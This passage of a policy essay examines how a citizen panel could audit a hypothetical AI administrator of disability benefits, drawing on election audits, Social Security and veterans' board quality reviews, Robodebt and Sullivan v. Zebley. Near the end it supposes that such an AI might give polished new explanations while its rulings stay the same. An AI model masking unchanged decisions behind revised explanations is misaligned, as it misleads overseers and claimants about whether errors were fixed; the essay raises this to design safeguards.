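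Batch audits involve much more counting, because officials tally every ballot in a chosen batch. In 2024, Georgia's counties hand counted 442 batches from the presidential race. Of these, 381 matched the machine count exactly, and the differences in the other 61 were within the range officials expect from hand counting, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024). Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that the state's November 2026 audit covered 20 contests and more than a million ballots, with a 99.98 percent match. Colorado has run these audits since 2017 and says it has never found a discrepancy caused by faulty voting equipment, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says*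 (2026).

Some critics reject samples altogether. The former CBS correspondent Lara Logan called the Texas audit "worse than useless" and demanded a review of every ballot, and the podcaster Joe Oltmann wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit". Like VA in its complaint about 0.27 percent, they judge the evidence by the share of ballots checked. Logan also demanded an investigation of whether voters were eligible, which no ballot audit can provide because it checks only the counting. Similarly, a panel reading rulings would miss claims that the administrator lost and never decided.

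Ordinary people can do much of this work. Wyoming lawmakers required a hand count of 5 percent of ballots in certain 2026 races, a fixed-percentage audit rather than a risk-limiting one. County clerks supervised the counters, who included election workers, small business owners and other local people, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). Campbell County's team found ten discrepancies and traced all of them to its own counting errors, not the machines. Goshen County spent a little over $350 on its audit.

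### Ballots and rulings

Wyoming's counters could resolve their discrepancies because a ballot nearly always has a clear correct reading. In Kansas, audits of the three closest statewide contests changed fewer than 100 votes in total. The state's elections director said every change involved a voter who had marked the ballot oddly, for example by circling a name instead of filling in the oval.

A ruling on whether someone is "unable to work" may have no such plain reading. The panel might record 100 errors in its 1,200 readings or only ten, depending on its standard of review. Those error rates would be 7.5 points apart, with margins of error of about 1.6 and 0.5 points respectively. A larger sample would shrink the margins but would not bring the two rates closer together. The VA letters raised a milder version of this problem. Staff had accepted the missing evidence and favourable findings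 as defects in 2025, but in its formal reply in March 2026 VA maintained that the automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements" and that the rules set no minimum number of favourable findings.

Ballot auditors also have something independent to compare with the machine's answer. For a disability ruling, the nearest equivalent is the claimant's file, with its doctors' notes and work records. But the panel would mostly read the administrator's own explanation, which is like a ballot that the voting machine printed and nobody checked. If the explanation misstated a lifting limit, the ruling would still match it, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

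An election audit also has a different purpose. It has to confirm one outcome, and officials can safely ignore errors too few to change it. The Georgia software check that CBS News described compared images of all 4.2 million ballots from November 2026 with the official count and found 204 discrepancies, none of which affected a result. A random sample of 1,200 ballots would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one. In a benefits system, 204 wrong rulings would give 204 people the wrong outcome, however accurate the rest were.

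A panel could still borrow the stopping rule if the public first agreed on a tolerable error rate. If that rate were 2 percent and the panel found 15 or fewer errors in 1,200 readings, it could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below the limit. If it found 20, it could not tell either way and would need to read more. Election officials who remain unsure can count every ballot, but reading every ruling would take 100,000 people a year. The panel's next 1,200 readings would take another year, during which the administrator would issue another 10 million rulings.

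## What happened when Social Security sampled its own decisions?

Congressional auditors, an inspector general and a federal court have examined how Social Security sampled its own disability decisions. The agency's reviewers were employees who knew the rules and could read the whole file, advantages that a lay panel would lack. But the number of errors they reported depended heavily on which cases they sampled and on what the agency let them count as an error.

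### Checking the state agencies

Social Security's federal quality reviewers check some of the decisions that state agencies make on disability claims. Ho and colleagues describe regional staff drawing cases at random before the decisions are final and asking whether the evidence and Social Security's policy support them.

The Social Security Administration's *DDS Quality Performance Standards* (2024) requires state agencies to reach 90.6 percent "performance accuracy" on first decisions. This is the share of cases that reviewers do not have to send back, whether to correct the decision or to collect more evidence. A separate standard requires 97 percent "decisional accuracy", which counts a case as wrong only if the correction changed the result or the state agency failed to make the correction within 90 days of the end of the quarter. With 2.36 million first decisions in fiscal 2025, the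 states could have met both standards even if about 222,000 cases needed to be sent back and about 71,000 counted as wrong.

Social Security gives grants far more attention than refusals. For most kinds of claim, the law requires it to check at least half of the states' favourable decisions before it pays anyone, according to the Social Security Administration's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026). This check is called pre-effectuation review. Social Security uses a predictive model to pick cases from among the decisions most likely to be wrong. Reviewers may also read refusals picked by a similar model, but no law sets a minimum, and the number varies by state. State agencies must correct the errors that this optional review finds, but the errors do not lower their accuracy scores.

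Reviewing mostly grants lowers the number of people paid. Suppose a state agency decides 1,000 claims and grants 400, and that 20 of the grants and 20 of the refusals are wrong. The agency pays the right number of people, though not all the right people. Now suppose reviewers, guided by the model, read half the grants and catch 15 of the 20 wrong ones, but read only one refusal in 100. They will probably catch none of the wrong refusals. The agency ends up paying 385 people when 400 qualify, and every correction has taken money from a claimant. Appeals raise the number again, but they help only the people who file them.

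### Two rules that limit what counts as an error

Social Security forbids its reviewers to call a decision an error just because they would have decided the case differently, which it calls "substitution of judgment." The Social Security Administration's *Federal Quality Review of Disability Det* (2025), part of its staff manual, gives the example of a state agency's medical consultant who concludes from a complete file that a claimant can lift 20 pounds occasionally and 10 pounds frequently, which leads to a grant. The reviewing doctor concludes from the same file that the claimant can lift 50 pounds occasionally and 25 frequently, which would lead to a refusal. The grant stands because the reviewing doctor can't point to any evidence that the consultant overlooked or any policy that the consultant misapplied.

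The manual's other example concerns an older claimant, limited to unskilled light work, who had been a cashier and stocked shelves once a month. The state agency matched the old job to an occupation that was now too demanding for the claimant, and granted the claim. The reviewers thought the job better matched a simpler cashier's occupation, which the claimant could still have done, but again they had to accept the grant. To record a decision as wrong, a reviewer must show that it contradicts the evidence, lacks enough evidence or breaks a specific requirement, and must cite the policy concerned. If the decision is right but the reasons are poor or missing, the reviewer writes proper reasons instead of returning the case.

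The other rule, "probability of reversal", covers incomplete files. Suppose a state agency grants a claim without getting one clinic's records, but the rest of the file establishes the disability beyond doubt. Under the Social Security Administration's *Probability of Reversal (POR) in the Quality Review Process* (2026), revised on 25 November 2026, the reviewer notes the gap and lets the case through. The reviewer must be certain that the missing evidence would change neither the decision nor the length of the disability, and otherwise sends the case back.

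Some exceptions protect refused claimants. If a state agency refuses all or part of a claim at reconsideration, reviewers must return an incomplete file, because the next appeal goes to a judge who needs the full record. The law also requires a medical history of at least 12 months before an agency finds that someone is not disabled, so reviewers must also return a first refusal without one.

The ban on substituted judgement stops reviewers from taking over the decision, and the probability of reversal rule spares claimants a delay that would not change the outcome. But both rules also make the accuracy rate look better. A file that reviewers let through despite missing evidence is not sent back, so it counts as accurate. A state agency could fail to request the same kind of record in thousands of cases and still score well, as long as the remaining evidence was always strong enough. Reviewers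 do have to record each such gap in a case note with a category code, so someone could count them.

More seriously, the ban on substituted judgement hides bias in close cases, where the evidence can support either result. A state agency could decide every close case against the claimant, or every one in the claimant's favour, and reviewers could record no errors in those decisions. The bias would show up only if someone looked at the close cases together.

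GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, criticised this kind of weakness in *Social Security Disability* (1994). Social Security was reporting that state agencies were 94 percent accurate, but GAO said its review was designed to detect errors only where a judgement about eligibility was clearly wrong. The agency had not examined since 1980 whether its accuracy standards were effective. GAO still thought the checks before payment were worth the money, and credited them with saving more than $2 billion.

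### Three readings of the same files

Administrative law judges rank above the state agencies, and the Appeals Council, Social Security's highest appeal body, ranks above the judges. The Council reviewed every decision the judges made until the mid-1970s, when, as the caseload grew, it stopped reviewing those that nobody had appealed. Judges were also overturning a growing share of the states' refusals, from 39 percent in 1969 to 52 percent in 1978, according to figures from Senator Henry Bellmon in GAO's *Social Security's Bellmon Reviews* (1989). In 1980 Congress adopted Bellmon's amendment, which required the agency to resume reviewing judges' decisions without waiting for an appeal.

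The agency began with a study of 3,600 recent decisions, both grants and refusals. Two groups of reviewers decided the cases again without knowing the judges' rulings, and their answers did not affect any claimant. The judges had granted 64 percent of the claims. The Appeals Council, applying the same standards as the judges, would have granted 48 percent. Another office, applying the stricter instructions that bind state agencies, would have granted 13 percent. The Social Security Administration published these figures in *The Bellmon Report* in 1982.

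In the study, the judges granted 640 of every 1,000 claims. The Council would have refused 37 percent of those, leaving about 403. It would also have granted 21 percent of the 360 claims that the judges refused, or about 76, for a total of 479. If the Council had corrected only the grants, about 403 people would have received benefits, 16 percent fewer than it thought were entitled to them.

The agency treated the Council's answers as correct in the study, though there was some reason to doubt them because the Council had not met the claimants. In a related test, judges re-decided a set of cases after staff had removed everything that came from the claimant's in-person appearance. The share of claims granted fell from more than 60 percent to 46 percent. The Council and the judges also agreed on the reason for a decision much less often than on the result.

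### The Bellmon review

The study also found that the Council disagreed more often with grants by judges who granted a high proportion of claims. In October 1981 the agency used this finding to choose which judges to review. The details come from *Ass'n of Admin. Law Judges, Inc. v. Heckler* (1984), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in a lawsuit the judges brought. The 106 judges who granted 70 percent or more of claims, about 13 percent of all judges, had to send every grant to headquarters before the agency would pay it. The agency at first also included hearing offices that granted 74 percent or more, but soon dropped them.

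The full plan drew cases in four ways. Decisions by individually selected judges made up 63 percent of the review, a national random sample 21 percent, and referrals from the office that carried out decisions 16 percent. The plan also included grants by newly appointed judges, but the ruling does not list their share separately. In April 1982 the agency raised the proportion of grants it reviewed from about 7.5 percent to 15 percent.

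Once a judge was under review, the agency read all, three quarters, half or a quarter of the judge's grants, depending on how often the Council intervened in that judge's decisions (the "own-motion rate"). A judge could leave the programme after three months in a row at a rate of 5 percent or less. The agency later relaxed this threshold to roughly the rate in the random sample. During 1982 it also began choosing judges by their own-motion rates instead of their grant rates (the court dates the change to April, the department to December).

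Own-motion rates were a fairer test, but until mid-1983 the programme left out refusals that claimants had not appealed. A judge who refused a doubtful claim therefore ran little risk of a bad score, while a judge who granted it might have every grant reviewed. The judges' association argued that this encouraged its members to decide close cases against claimants. One judge testified that he felt compelled to practise "defensive adjudication".

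### Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler

The association sued in 1983, claiming that the programme violated the independence federal law gives judges in deciding cases. Much of the evidence concerned Louis Hays, the official in charge. One goal in his performance plan was to reduce grant rates, and he had told colleagues that a fall in those rates was "good news". In 1980 a working group had advised including some refusals in the review to avoid bias, and the agency's lawyers had also suggested it, but Hays at first decided against it. He said that claimants already appealed many refusals, that a high grant rate went with a high error rate, and that his aim was better decisions. He had also warned that the agency might consider "other steps" against judges who did not improve, which judges took as a threat of dismissal.

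Judges in Social Security's office in Fort Smith, Arkansas, granted about 90 percent of claims, and agency reviewers in a separate programme there found serious weaknesses in their decisions. According to an official who trained one of the judges, the judge said he did not read the department's regulations. Judge Joyce Hens Green, who heard the lawsuit, accepted that the agency was genuinely concerned about the quality of that judge's work.

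Part of the dispute was about whose law the reviewers were applying. Social Security did not accept some federal court rulings as binding in later cases, so the Council could mark a judge wrong for an award of benefits that a court would have upheld. The association argued that this inflated own-motion rates. Green called the policy's legality questionable but found no evidence that it had led any judge to refuse benefits that were due. A similar problem would arise if citizens had to measure an AI administrator's rulings against its own guidelines, because they could check whether the rulings followed the guidelines but not whether the guidelines fitted the founding text.

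In June 1984, under a new official, the agency stopped choosing judges for review and turned to national random samples of grants and unappealed refusals. It explained that own-motion rates for the chosen judges and the random sample had moved closer together. That September, Green found that the agency had kept "an unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates" and that the programme had "violated the spirit" of the law protecting judges. No evidence showed that any judge had knowingly given in to the pressure, but she thought it common sense that it might have influenced some close cases. Because the agency had already changed course, she ordered no remedy and dismissed the suit.

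While the review programme ran, the share of claims that judges granted fell from 61.8 percent in fiscal 1981 to 54.5 percent in 1983, then rose to 58.3 percent in 1985 and 63.5 percent in 1988. GAO could not say whether the review had caused the drop, and the department pointed out that Congress had changed the disability programme significantly in the same years.

### What the random sample found

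After 1984 the random sample usually included 5 to 6 percent of the judges' grants. It was limited to workers under 59 claiming only disability insurance, which is for people with enough years of paid work. Analysts read each file, which delayed payment by about 25 days, and sent the doubtful ones to the Council.

GAO found that the Council objected to about 9 percent of the 5,860 grants in the fiscal 1985 sample, reversing 231 and sending 298 back to the hearing offices. The rest went through for payment. In the earlier study, the Council would have refused 37 percent of grants. The cases were different, but so was the standard. In the study the Council decided every case afresh, while in the live review it could intervene only if it saw a legal error, an abuse of discretion, too little evidence or a broad policy question.

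Most of the claimants whose cases the Council objected to still won benefits. By January 1989, they included 278 of the 298 whose cases it had sent back and 156 of the 231 it had refused. Of the 136 reversals that claimants took to court, judges upheld 12, overturned 59 and sent 64 back, and one was still pending. The review had kept 92 people, or 1.6 percent of the sample, off the benefit rolls.

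Social Security argued that winning benefits later does not prove that the original grant was right, because some claimants had applied again after their health worsened and others had brought new evidence. Relatively few of the later awards, about 59 of 434, came from new applications. If the Council was right to refuse all 59 the first time, the figure rises from 1.6 to 2.6 percent. New evidence on the original claim is harder to allow for, since GAO tracked the outcomes by computer and did not reread the files. The error rate for the judges' grants was therefore between about 2 and 9 percent, depending on whether an error means an objection or a different final result.

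The review saved about $6.2 million in benefits and cost $2.4 million. GAO's draft had suggested that Congress might let the agency review cases after payment, so that nobody had to wait, but GAO dropped the idea when it recalculated the savings. The calculation left out the delays to claimants. The great majority waited about a month longer, and those whose cases the Council reversed or sent back waited between 10 and 43 months.

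The agency wasted the programme's potential to measure accuracy. If the 5,860 cases were a simple random sample, the agency could have used them to estimate the Council's objection rate to within about 0.7 percentage points, and repeated samples would have shown whether the rate was rising. The agency had stopped circulating results for individual judges in 1986 because of continuing sensitivity after the lawsuit, and it stopped producing detailed reports after that fiscal year. Analysts kept submitting their findings, but nobody evaluated or summarised them.

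### Sending cases back

Social Security tried again in 1998, this time reviewing mainly the judges' grants most likely to contain errors. Quality staff selected between about 6,400 and 8,500 cases a year. If they disagreed with a grant, they sent it to the Council, which could return it to the judge. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Office of Hearings and Appeals Pre-Effectuation Review Process* (2005) examined 191 of these returned cases. In 179 of them, the Council had found that the evidence did not fully support the grant. On review, the judges confirmed 175 of the grants and reversed eight. The second decision came an average of 342 days after the first.

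The Inspector General did not judge whether the final decisions were right, but suggested several reasons for the low number of reversals. The Council might have returned cases that had flaws that did not affect the result, or that needed no further review. Judges might have found new evidence that supported the grant, or failed to consider the Council's criticisms properly. In 24 cases there was no sign that the judge had collected more evidence. Social Security replied that its own data showed a refusal rate more than twice as high, and that the programme was not meant to change results.

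Refusals were more likely than grants to change. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Oversight of Administrative Law Judge Decisional Quality* (2017) describes 50 cases that the Council sent back in fiscal 2015 after claimants appealed. Judges reversed their decisions in 21 of them. Because claimants chose whether to appeal, these cases do not show that refusals in general were less accurate. But they suggest that a reviewer with limited time may correct more results by reading doubtful refusals than doubtful grants.

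The same audit found a flaw in the score that Social Security uses to evaluate its judges. The "agree rate" is the share of appealed decisions that the Council leaves alone. Nationally, it was 88 percent in June 2016, above the goal of 85. It covers only the refusals, partial refusals and dismissals that claimants appeal, or about 23 percent of the judges' output, so it measures less of the work of judges who grant more claims. The Council had reviewed 25 of 505 decisions by a judge who granted 87 percent of claims, and 167 of 546 by one who granted 40 percent.

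### The quality division of 2010

Social Security set up a quality division in 2010, according to the Social Security Administration's *Quality Assurance Reviews* (2015). Before payment, the division can review a decision within 60 days. At this stage it must select cases at random or by some other feature of the case, and may not select them by the identity of the judge or office. After payment, senior officials can order a focused review of almost any subject, including a particular judge, office or policy, and can use the agency's data to decide what to review.

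A focused review usually takes 60 to 90 random decisions from a chosen period. Analysts study a quarter of them in depth, looking for patterns such as which doctors and representatives appear in the files and how long the hearings lasted. The first focused review, in fiscal 2011, concerned a judge in the Huntington office. If a single AI administrator decided every case, reviewers would have no judges to compare, but they could still compare one kind of case, such as claims from people who had tried a job and given up, with others. Ho and colleagues recommend a related method, searching for the issues or fact patterns that produce an unusual share of successful appeals.

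In its first random review, the division examined 3,692 grants from fiscal 2011. It found no quality problems in about 78 percent and sent 17 percent back to judges. The judges later denied or dismissed about 23 percent of those cases, so the review probably changed the result in about 4 percent of the sample. The division reversed only five grants itself.

*Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014), a report by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, examined 44 judges whom Congress had asked about. In at least two years, each judge had decided 700 or more cases and granted at least 85 percent of them. Auditors randomly sampled 275 of these judges' grants and questioned 216. They accepted 31, and the other 28 files were missing or incomplete. The quality division then reviewed the 216 questioned cases and would have let 88 stand unchanged.

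| What counts as an error | Cases out of 275 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors doubted the decision | 216 | 79 percent |
| Quality division found it legally insufficient or not fully supported | 128 | 47 percent |
| Division would have reversed it or sent it back | 113 | 41 percent |
| Claim would probably have failed in the end (estimate) | 38 | 14 percent |
| Division would have refused the claim itself | 5 | 2 percent |

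The estimate of 38 adds the five reversals, 29 of the 108 cases that the division would have sent back, and four of the 28 that nobody could review. The auditors based the 29 on how often the same judges had refused returned cases before. Extending the result to all of the judges' 180,000 or so grants over seven years, they concluded that about 24,900 had been improper, at a cost of roughly $2 billion. These results don't describe judges in general, since the auditors chose the group for its unusually high output and grant rates. Even for one group of files, the error rate could be anything from 2 to 79 percent.

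### What a lay panel could borrow

The auditors were not lay readers, but they were outsiders checking specialists' work. If the quality division was right about the 216 cases, and the auditors were right to pass the 31, then the auditors doubted 88 of 119 sound decisions. One reason, the Inspector General suggested, is that the division's analysts may have found support in the medical records that the judge's written reasons did not mention. A lay panel that mainly read the AI administrator's explanations would have the same difficulty. It could identify badly explained rulings, but it would need specialists to check the file before it called the result wrong.

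Specialists would also have to read some of the rulings that the panel had passed, or they would find its false alarms but not the errors it missed. The 1981 study is a useful precedent because the Appeals Council received all the cases in which the judge and the other office disagreed, mixed with 300 in which they agreed, without knowing which were which.

The panel would be better placed to interpret ordinary words such as "unable to work". But the ban on substituted judgement would stop it from applying the public's reading of them, and without the ban it would become the final interpreter of the founding text. The 1981 study avoided that choice because its reviewers decided each case afresh and their answers did not change the claimant's outcome. A panel could do the same with a random mix of grants and refusals. For the warehouse worker who can sit for four hours a day, specialists could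 first establish the medical facts. The panel could then decide, without seeing the ruling, whether such a person is unable to work.

If the panel would have granted 60 percent of those claims and the administrator had granted 50 percent, the gap would suggest that the administrator read the phrase more narrowly than these twelve citizens did. It would not prove the administrator wrong, since three sets of specialists granted 64, 48 and 13 percent of the same claims. The gap would still be worth publishing, because a case-by-case count of clear errors might miss it.

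A panel measuring the administrator in this way could read rulings after they took effect, so no claimant would have to wait for it. But people whose cases it thought were wrongly decided might get no remedy. By the time the Inspector General's auditors asked about the 216 doubtful grants, the agency had put them into effect, and its regulations no longer allowed it to act on them. Claimants would need a right to have their cases reopened if the panel thought the administrator had wrongly refused them.

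## Does finding errors change later rulings?

If the lay panel found 60 wrong rulings, correcting them would help only those 60 claimants. Other claimants would benefit only if the people who run the AI administrator used the findings to change how it decides. ACUS (2021), the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, separates quality review from appeals because the main purpose of quality review is not to correct individual cases. In a report to ACUS, Ho and colleagues argued that quality reviewers may be better placed than appeal judges to see why deciders make mistakes. The Board of Veterans' Appeals ran a quality review programme for years, and the way it picked cases allowed researchers to test whether the reviews helped.

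### The veterans' board experiment

The Board has about 90 judges, who hear appeals from veterans when VA has refused all or part of a claim. A veteran who loses there can go to the U.S. Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of VA. The court can affirm the Board's decision, reverse it, or remand it (send it back for the Board to decide again).

In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to measure its accuracy and reduce remands. The Board randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions, and a team of full-time staff lawyers read them before they went out. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft.

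*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) uses the Board's internal records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the review office and later said he had come to suspect "that our work was not benefiting veterans."

Because drafts were drawn at random for review, the effect of the review could be tested. The reviewed and unreviewed drafts contain about the same mix of difficult files, careless judges and determined veterans, so any later difference in outcomes larger than chance would explain can be attributed to the review. If the lawyers had picked the drafts that looked weakest, veterans might have appealed those cases more often than others even after the review had improved them, and the programme would have looked harmful.

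The researchers found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent decisions back. They describe their estimates as precise, which is plausible given the size of the data. If the lawyers read 30,000 of the 600,000 decisions and veterans appealed about 10 percent of all decisions, a simple comparison of appeal rates would have a margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points. A fall from 10 to 9.5 percent would probably have shown up. The comparison of remands is rougher because the court sees only the appealed cases. With 3,000 reviewed decisions on appeal and a remand rate near 75 percent, the margin is about 1.6 points, which is still small enough to detect a programme that caught a good share of the errors.

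If judges learned from the memoranda and wrote all their later decisions more carefully, both groups would have improved together and the comparison would still show no difference. The court's record shows no sign of this. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) reports that the court reversed or remanded, at least in part, about 67 percent of the decisions it reviewed on the merits in fiscal 1999 and 2000. Two decades later, it sent back about 80 percent of appealed decisions. The two figures don't have quite the same basis, and the law and the Board's workload changed in between, so results might have been worse without the reviews.

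### The 94 percent accuracy rate

While the reviews were failing to reduce remands, the Board reported that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. It reported 94 percent for 2018, when it raised its output by 62 percent to 85,288 decisions. Ho and his co-author David Marcus criticized the 94 percent figure in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion article republished by Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. They wrote that the reviewers had found defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate the court did in the same decisions. The court still sent back about three quarters of the appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error.

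Veterans appeal fewer than one decision in ten and presumably choose the weaker ones, so the second figure doesn't mean that three quarters of all the passed decisions were bad. If they appeal 8 percent and the court returns 80 percent of those, it returns about 6 percent of everything the Board decides, which matches an accuracy rate of 94 percent. But this would support the Board only if nearly all the unappealed decisions were sound and its reviewers and the court objected to the same cases, which they often didn't. Veterans were about as likely to appeal a decision that the reviewers had passed as one that nobody had reviewed, so the reviewers' approval was of little use in predicting what would happen next.

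The researchers concluded that the programme was ineffective "likely by design". Each error that reviewers recorded lowered the accuracy rate, which the Board quoted in its annual reports and at congressional hearings. Performance figures could also affect its funding. A strict reviewer would have helped the judges correct their drafts but made the Board look worse. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* quotes Ames as saying that talented lawyers had spent their time "producing an essentially arbitrary number". VA's general counsel had questioned the rate in 2010 because so many cases were coming back from the court, and in 2017 about 100 of the Board's staff lawyers sent congressional committees a statement saying they had lost confidence in its management.

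The Board's reviewers originally counted errors of format, such as bad grammar, and in fiscal 2001 its accuracy rate was 87 percent. GAO, an outside auditor, encouraged the Board to stop counting them, saying that they made its decisions look less accurate than they were, because no court would send a case back for a spelling mistake. Without format errors the rate was 92 percent. The advice was reasonable, because trivial errors can hide serious ones, and GAO's test for a serious error was whether the court would act on it. But the reviewers' later standard was far more forgiving than the court's. An agency that drops some kinds of error for a good reason can go on to drop others, and its accuracy rate will rise each time even if its decisions don't improve.

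### What GAO found in 2023

Congress asked GAO to review the programme again, and *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) presented the findings as testimony that November. By then the Board was sampling about 300 drafts a month, three times as many as the citizen panel would read. Its reviewers recorded an error only if they considered it "undebatable" and the chief of the office and most of its lawyers agreed. The official categories were mistakes in customer service, mistakes in procedure, and mistakes of fact or law that clearly changed the outcome. Inadequate explanation was not a category of its own, although it made up about three quarters of the court's reasons for sending cases back.

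The judges did not have to act on what the reviewers found, and nobody recorded whether they did. In fiscal 2022 the reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts (8.1 percent) under the newer of the Board's two appeal systems. Even if the judges had corrected all 144, the same error rate among unchecked drafts would have left about 1,760 faulty decisions. A single official calculated the accuracy rate, and the Board had lost the original data for fiscal 2019 and 2020, so GAO could not verify the rate for those years.

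GAO made four recommendations, and the Board has since acted on some of them. In January 2024 it began to involve more than one official in the calculation. By June 2024 it required judges to say in writing whether they accepted the reviewers' criticism and would fix the error. It also consulted Social Security about charts that show whether a type of mistake is common to all judges or limited to a few. GAO's list of recommendations, updated through October 2024, shows all four as open.

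The Board rejected a proposed study of how consistently its judges decide because it thought the study would threaten their independence. Similar worries had led Social Security to stop circulating individual judges' results in 1986. This argument is weaker for an AI administrator, which has no individual judges to shield from their managers, although it would still need protection from a government that wanted more refusals.

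### The Board's defence

At the hearing where GAO testified, Kenneth Arnold, the Board's vice chairman, disputed that remands measure accuracy. According to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (2024), he said veterans did not appeal 92 percent of the Board's decisions. When the court's judges ruled on the merits, they affirmed about 500 decisions a year and reversed one or two dozen. The judges never saw the 78 percent of appeals that went back to the Board under agreements between the lawyers. Arnold compared these agreements to legal settlements and said they generate $45 to $50 million a year in lawyers' fees, while few veterans end up with a higher payment.

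Morgan Luttrell, the subcommittee's chairman, cited the same record as evidence against the Board. He said that, by the court's count, only 5 percent of the refusals that veterans had appealed in fiscal 2022 were legally correct. His figure is close to Arnold's, since 500 affirmances among 7,000 to 9,000 appeals is about 6 percent. They disagreed about the many cases that VA agrees to take back. Court officials told GAO that these agreements generally acknowledge a legal or factual mistake or a need for more information. The Board replied that they often have no bearing on the quality of its decision.

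Ames, the former head of the Board's review office and a critic of its accuracy rate, offers the Board some support. Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery*, argue that the court misreads a 1940s Supreme Court precedent about judging agencies by the reasons they give, and that much of the court's work is therefore wasted. If they are right, the remand rate exaggerates the number of veterans who received the wrong answer. The review programme would still have missed its stated goal of reducing remands, and it did not reduce appeals either. But the experiment would have measured only whether reviews kept cases out of court, not whether more veterans received what the law entitled them to.

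### Robodebt's unread rulings

The Board's reviewers worked for the body they were checking. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income, the critics were members of an independent tribunal who could cancel a debt, but the scheme continued anyway.

People who received a debt notice could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. According to a minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the tribunal began making decisions in 2016 that questioned the legal basis for averaging tax data. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal for almost 40 years, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. He held that averaged tax data was not strong enough evidence of a debt and that recipients had no duty to disprove it with old payslips,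 according to The New Daily (2023). The royal commission later counted 424 cases in which the tribunal had rejected the method, while Carney put the number at 220 in a University of Sydney article (2023). Despite hundreds of rulings that found the same fault, the scheme ran until 2019. It wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

Each ruling bound the government only in the case before the tribunal. The Department of Human Services could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, and Carney said it usually did so quickly when a major policy was at stake. This time it did not appeal. First-level hearings were private, but an appeal would have made the reasoning public. The royal commission, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept averaging. The other department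 involved avoided the bad publicity that would have followed if people had known how many such decisions there were. Carney adds that the government did not tell all the tribunal's members about the rulings or mention them in later cases, so each member might have had to work out the problem from scratch.

Some officials had not read the rulings. Ms Bundy, a manager in the appeals branch, told the commission that 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, The New Daily (2023) reported. That is about 33 decisions per person per year. The branch had other work, but a clerk who tallied only the reasons for lost cases would have seen the same one recurring. Bundy also said she had not read legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful.

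The commission made 57 recommendations, several of them intended to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions again. The Australian Greens complain in *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* that ministers accepted all the recommendations in principle but have not carried out some of the most important, including limits on which decisions a machine may make without human oversight.

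### Deciding a decade of claims again

In the United States, *Sullivan v. Zebley* led to a very different result because it was a class action on behalf of everyone refused under the same rule. It concerned Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment for poor people who are elderly or disabled. Adults whose illness was not severe enough to meet Social Security's official list could still qualify by showing that they were unable to work, but children had no equivalent way to qualify. An appeals court declared the rules for children invalid on 10 August 1988, and the Supreme Court agreed on 20 February 1990, according to the Social Security Administration (1992).

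The class covered decisions from January 1980 to 27 February 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Reconsider Disability Benefits* reported that Social Security said in July 1991 it would write to more than 500,000 children it had refused disability benefits. Each child had 120 days to ask for a new decision, and the agency expected to pay more than $2 billion in back benefits over five years. The agency later redecided hundreds of thousands of old cases and rewrote its rules with help from the children's lawyers.

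The remedy was so slow that an eight-year-old whom the agency refused in 1980 was about 19 when the letters went out. The class covered decisions made up to February 1990, so it included children refused in the 18 months after the appeals court had rejected the rules. Some of the new decisions were also unsatisfactory. In May 1993 the agency agreed to decide some cases yet again, this time without the usual right of appeal, according to the Social Security Administration.

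The number of children receiving the benefit grew from 264,000 in 1989 to 955,000 in 1996. Many observers credited the ruling, although the agency also changed its medical standards in those years and a recession increased the number of poor families. Congress then tightened the definition of childhood disability, and Social Security had to reassess 288,000 children who were already receiving payments. By November 1998, with 98 percent of the reviews done, it had found about 115,300 of them ineligible, or about four in ten, before later appeals, according to GAO's *Supplemental Security Income*. Even when a court makes an agency apply the law to everyone, lawmakers can change the law because the result costs too much. A citizen panel that read the founding text generously might provoke the same reaction.

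### Publication and a duty to answer

The least expensive power to give the panel is the right to publish each ruling it thinks wrong, without the claimant's name, along with its reasons, its standard of review and the total number of rulings it has read. Staff would have to remove identifying details, and a person with a rare illness in a small town might still be recognisable. The larger risk is that a published error rate becomes a target, as it did at the Board, where the people who calculated the rate also suffered from a bad result. An office independent of the administrator should therefore keep the data and calculate the rate.

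Publication would have changed the politics of Robodebt, but it changed little at the Board, whose high remand rate was public for years. The people who run the administrator should also have to answer each finding. They might have 60 days to accept it or contest it in a public court. If they accepted it, they would have to say how many other people it affected and what they had changed. They could not then lose case after case in private and carry on, as the Australian department did. At 60 findings a year, writing the answers would take little work. Contested findings would take up lawyers' and judges' time, but a court, rather than the panel, would have the final say on what the founding text means.

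An AI system can produce a polished answer to any criticism, so its explanations may change while its rulings stay the same. Arnold described something similar at the Board, where a remand usually leads to a new decision with a fuller explanation of why the veteran can't have the benefit. To guard against this, the operators could run the faulted cases through the corrected system, along with similar cases they had not seen in advance, and give the panel the new rulings.

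### A wider sample

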